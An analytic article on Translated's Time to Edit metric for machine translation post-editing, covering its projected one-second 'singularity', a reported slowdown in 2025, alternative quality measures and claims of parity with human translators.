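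The version that started from the usual mixture had a higher BLEU score than the one that started from Google Translate, 70.0 against 66.7, and a slightly better HTER. Their COMET scores were equal. The professionals preferred the Google Translate version, placing it first in 57% of their judgements against 47% for the other, and found fewer serious errors in it. The mixture may have gained BLEU points because over a third of its segments were exact matches copied from earlier human translations, which are likely to resemble a human reference. Nobody recorded editing times, so the test cannot show which version would have been quicker to correct.

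Automatic scores suit developers who want to know whether a change has improved an engine. They can rerun the same test set in minutes, at almost no cost, and get the same score for the same output. Professional judgement is slower and more expensive, but it can identify which errors are serious. TTE suits a company that already pays translators and wants to know how much of their time a translation takes. It needs a large volume of live work, and nobody can rerun last year's jobs with this year's engine under the same conditions.

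TTE values from different organisations are comparable only if the organisations time and filter the work in the same way. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn dropped sentences with a pause of two minutes or more. Moran and colleagues set the limit at five minutes, or 15 for patents, and Translated removes sentences that take over 10 seconds per word. Koponen and colleagues divided editing time by the number of words in the corrected translation instead of the source.

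Editing output from the best statistical engine of 2016 took 4.06 seconds per word, and editing DeepL's output in 2023 took 3.58, both for English news translated into Spanish. The difference is not a reliable measure of progress over those seven years, because professionals edited the first and students the second, on different texts and with different rules for removing slow sentences.

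## What the trend shows and where it flattened

Translated has published its long-term average as a chart and a few rounded numbers. Warner's magazine feature puts the average at well over 3 seconds per word in 2014, and TNW gives about 3.5 for 2015. It had fallen to around 3 by 2017 and around 2 by 2022. At those speeds, a translator would have needed 29 minutes to check and correct a 500-word page in 2015 and 17 minutes in 2022. Translated called the trend "surprisingly linear". In MultiLingual's interview *Marco Trombetti*, the chief executive described a fall in every month.

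### The one-second level

Translated allows one second per word for a translation without errors, which covers reading it, deciding that it is right and moving on. At that speed the 500-word page takes just over 8 minutes. The company calls the point at which average TTE falls to this level "singularity", meaning that a professional takes no longer to check a machine's translation than a colleague's. The word usually refers to a moment when AI progress escapes human control, but a machine could reach Translated's threshold without being able to do anything except translate.

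Translated's publications define singularity differently. The 2022 article compares the machine with a colleague's translation that needs no editing. ModernMT compares it with one that "may or may not require editing", which is an easier target because a translation with mistakes takes longer than one second per word to check and correct. *Time to Edit (TTE)*, which was still online in June 2026, describes singularity as TTE approaching zero, which can't happen while anyone still reads the translation.

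### Projecting the line

The published figures are enough to redo the projection:

**(3.5 − 2.0) ÷ 7 years ≈ 0.21 seconds per year**

At that rate, the remaining second would take 4.7 years to eliminate, and the average would reach one second around 2027. Rounding alone can move the date by most of a year. If the 2022 average was 2.1 seconds, the rate is 0.20 seconds per year and the remaining 1.1 seconds would take five and a half years. Silvio Gulizia, the company's head of content, similarly told Warner that the line crosses one second around 2028, but that it could be 2027 or 2029.

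Warner's earlier news report probably misstates the rate of decline. It gives the rate as a little more than a tenth of a second per year, but at 0.11 seconds per year the last second of decline would take nine years, until 2031, not 2027 or 2028 as the report projects. The report also has TTE falling from around 3 seconds in 2017 to just over 2 in 2022, which is almost 0.2 seconds per year.

Trombetti told TNW that the date applied only to the top ten languages and to texts of average complexity. He said machines had already reached that point in some specific domains and a few languages, and might never reach it for some rare languages.

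Translated had expected progress to slow as TTE approached one second. It hypothesized that this had not happened because the available resources were growing exponentially, as were the resources needed for each further reduction. It cites computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% annual increase in the number of words translated, and algorithms that needed 44 times less computation for training in 2019 than in 2012.

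Computing power that doubles every two years grows about 11-fold over seven years. Combined with a 44-fold gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to roughly 500 times as much computation. If a 500-fold increase produced the 1.5-second drop, removing the last second would take about another 60-fold increase. This is only a rough illustration, because the inputs describe the whole industry and Translated does not report testing the idea against its own spending.

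### The slowdown reported in December 2025

Trombetti was still confident in November 2023, when he presented the TTE data to the labour committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies (*Testo dell’intervento di Marco Trombetti*, 2023) and called progress "continuo, inarrestabile" (continuous, unstoppable). He said that within the decade machines would translate the main languages so well that almost none of his translators would be able to improve the result. He had been more careful in the MultiLingual interview, where he acknowledged that the last stretch might be more complex and take more years.

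Two years later he reported that the decline in correction times had stalled. On 4 December 2025 he gave a talk titled *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers* at ai-PULSE, a conference in Paris run by the French cloud company Scaleway. According to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, he showed that progress in machine translation quality had slowed for the first time since 2010 and that the projected date of singularity had moved to the early 2030s.

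Scaleway's summary links to a recording but gives no TTE value, no start date for the slowdown and no new rate of decline. Translated's own page on the talk, *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025), also omits these figures, but it confirms that improvements are slowing "even as models grow larger and more expensive". The new date is hard to interpret without those figures. TTE will never reach one second if it has stopped falling, so a date in the early 2030s is plausible only if TTE is still falling slowly or something makes it fall faster again. To go from 2 seconds in 2022 to 1 in 2032, TTE would have to fall by an average of 0.1 seconds per year, about half the old rate.

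Translated has not updated all of its own website to reflect this. *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, still online in September 2026, describes a linear decline lasting more than a decade and a singularity that is "rapidly approaching". OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026), published three months after the talk, is also out of date. It gives 3.5 seconds for 2015 and close to 2 for "today", but the second number was already more than three years old. If it had been current, TTE would have hardly moved since 2022.

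### Why the curve may have flattened

Trombetti blames the design of current models rather than a shortage of data or computing power. Most language models are autoregressive transformers, a type of neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Scaleway, he listed three weaknesses of this design: cutting text into tokens introduces ambiguity, the model cannot reason and write at the same time, and it learns only from what people have already written.

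The company's planned increase in computing gives him some support. OKDIARIO reports that Translated trained Lara, the language model that succeeded ModernMT, with 1.2 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). Translated's *The Power of Languages* announced a plan to use 20 million GPU hours in 2025. By the rough arithmetic above, that 17-fold increase should have cut Time to Edit by almost 0.7 seconds. But models trained with that computing power may not have reached translators by the time of the talk, so this is a weak test.

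The earlier part of the trend doesn't fit his explanation well. Between 2015 and 2022, translators moved from statistical engines to neural ones and then to transformers, but Translated saw no sudden drop in TTE at either change. If two new designs didn't change the slope, it is odd that the lack of a third would flatten it. Trombetti could answer that each new design arrived just as improvements to the last were running out, and that nothing has replaced the transformer since 2017. He also has a commercial interest in this explanation, since Translated is developing DVPS, a model meant to overcome the weaknesses he described.

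The curve would flatten even if the engines kept improving, because editors would still need time to read each translation. Suppose checking takes one second of the average time per word and correcting takes the rest. Correcting would then have taken 2.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 1 second in 2022, a fall of about 12% per year. The table extends that rate of decline and compares it with the straight line.

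| Year | Straight line | Correcting time falls 12% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | below 0 | 1.3 |

Both columns match the published values, because 3.1 and 2.9 both round to 3. The straight line must eventually level off, since it would otherwise put TTE at zero by 2031. In the right-hand column, the engine improves by the same percentage every year, yet the annual drop in TTE shrinks from 0.3 seconds at the start to less than 0.1 by 2025, and the average stays above one second. Translated also flattens the trend by leaving out unedited sentences.

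The level at which the curve flattened would help decide between these explanations. If it flattened at 1.3 seconds, translators would be spending little time on corrections, and reading time would be the likely cause. If it flattened at 1.9 seconds, they would still be spending almost as long correcting as checking, and the engine or the translators' habits would be a more likely cause.

One such habit is changing text that is already correct. Translated's *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* advises customers that a high TTE with few errors may point to an editor who is rewriting accurate text out of preference, which a better engine does not prevent. Careful editors may also have started reading more slowly, because of what Translated calls a "fluency trap", in which a language model's sentence reads so well that its mistakes are harder to spot.

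The sample may also have changed. Translators could use Lara in Matecat from 15 December 2024, so the average probably includes a new kind of engine from then on. Customers also increasingly publish some machine translations without a person editing every sentence. If they do this with the easy texts, translators are left with the hard ones, and average TTE can stay level or rise even as the engine improves.

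Reading time seems the safest of these explanations, because it must eventually slow the decline regardless of other factors. Without the missing numbers, it is unclear whether this had happened by 2025.

### Newer figures use other measures

Translated has since published quality figures for Lara, but they are not editing times. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, the company includes a chart called "Our Progress Toward Language Singularity", which shows errors per thousand words (EPT), although it looks like a continuation of the TTE trend. The chart compares Lara with a typical machine translation system, a median professional translator and one from the top 1%. The professionals translated chats, reviews and product descriptions without machine help, and reviewers marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each translation.

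These EPT figures are inconsistent with those from 2022. Translated then put raw machine translation at about 50 errors per thousand words, but the scale of the Lara chart, which includes a typical system, stops at 12. In *The Power of Languages*, the company gives Lara's error rate as 2.4, half the rate it reported in 2022 for text that two professionals had gone over. The material, the counting method, or both must have changed. If Lara did make only 2.4 errors per thousand words in everyday work, a translator would meet one error in about every 21 sentences of 20 words. Most sentences would then need no edit, and TTE would describe the few that did.

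Translated announced Lara 3 in July 2026 and used yet another measure to evaluate it. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) claims the largest improvement between two generations of the system, based on blind evaluations. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) explains that three professional translators marked each translation as good or bad, and a system scored a point when at least two marked it good. Lara 3 came first, ahead of Google, DeepL and two general-purpose models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An approval rate can't be converted into seconds, because a rejected sentence may need anything from a comma to a complete rewrite. The overview recommends that customers track TTE but gives no figure for Lara 3.

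That number would help test Trombetti's diagnosis, because Lara 3 addresses one of the weaknesses he listed, the dependence on past human text. Earlier versions were trained to reproduce human translations. In training, Lara 3 also produces several translations of a sentence, which an automatic judge modelled on professional reviewers then assesses. Translated's *What's new* (2026) dates Lara 3's general release to 16 October 2026. If TTE on texts of similar difficulty starts to fall again as translators adopt Lara 3, his explanation will be more plausible.

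### Would one second mean human parity?

Even if TTE reached one second, machines might not translate as well as people. Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German wind turbine maker ENERCON, told Warner that people mistake readable output for correct output. He wanted machines judged by the standards that apply to human translators, including whether the text follows the client's style guide, rather than by measures designed for machine translation. His point about style guides applies less now than it did in 2023, because Lara 3 accepts style instructions, although Translated limits them to ten per request.

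Kurz's main point still holds, because TTE measures how long an editor worked, and editors can miss serious errors in a fluent sentence. The Lara 3 test is limited in a different way, because it compared five machines with one another and included no human translation. The older EPT chart comes closest to what Kurz asked for, because reviewers counted errors in human and machine work in the same way.

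Earlier claims of parity have depended on how the test was set up. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced parity for Chinese and English, which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Researchers at the University of Zurich then had evaluators compare the two. Warner reports that the evaluators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time when they saw isolated sentences, but 37% when they saw whole documents. TTE has an advantage here because professionals edit sentences as part of a document and can fix a term that is inconsistent with an earlier page.

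Tom Kocmi, a researcher who helps run the annual translation contest at the WMT conference, considers parity claims unreliable. In the podcast episode *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, he explains that the contest now uses literary texts, social media posts and error-filled speech transcripts, and selects passages likely to be difficult, which exposes far more weaknesses than earlier tests did. He adds that the human translators in such comparisons contend with fatigue, time pressure and a ban on post-editing, so a machine may outperform them only because of these conditions. Translated's one-second level avoids this problem by using translations that need no correction, a stricter standard than average human work.

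### From translation to AI in general

Trombetti claims more broadly that translation shows what is coming next in the rest of AI. He told the Italian parliament that translation remains the most complex problem in AI because language is the most human thing we have. According to ModernMT, some experts believe that good translation requires so much understanding of context that progress in it is a fair proxy for progress towards human-level AI. Another argument for the claim is that researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a translation system, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

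That history shows that a technique can spread from translation to other uses, but it does not show that the seconds translators spend on each word track AI progress as a whole. ModernMT attributes the trend largely to its own adaptive engine, constant corrections from experts and Translated's efficient operations, and thinks it would be hard to match with public engines. Because the trend depends so much on one company's system, it is a poor gauge of other companies' systems.

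AI has since improved sharply at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Trombetti described a flat TTE curve five months into that period. Anyone who took it as a forecast for AI in general would have expected a slowdown and been badly wrong about mathematics.

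The record mathematics score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the T in GPT stands for transformer. Any limits that design may have in translation did not hold back progress in mathematics in the same way. The two measures also differ near the end of their scales. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and a model can keep gaining points until it has solved them all, but TTE includes the time a person takes to read every word, which a better model does little to reduce.
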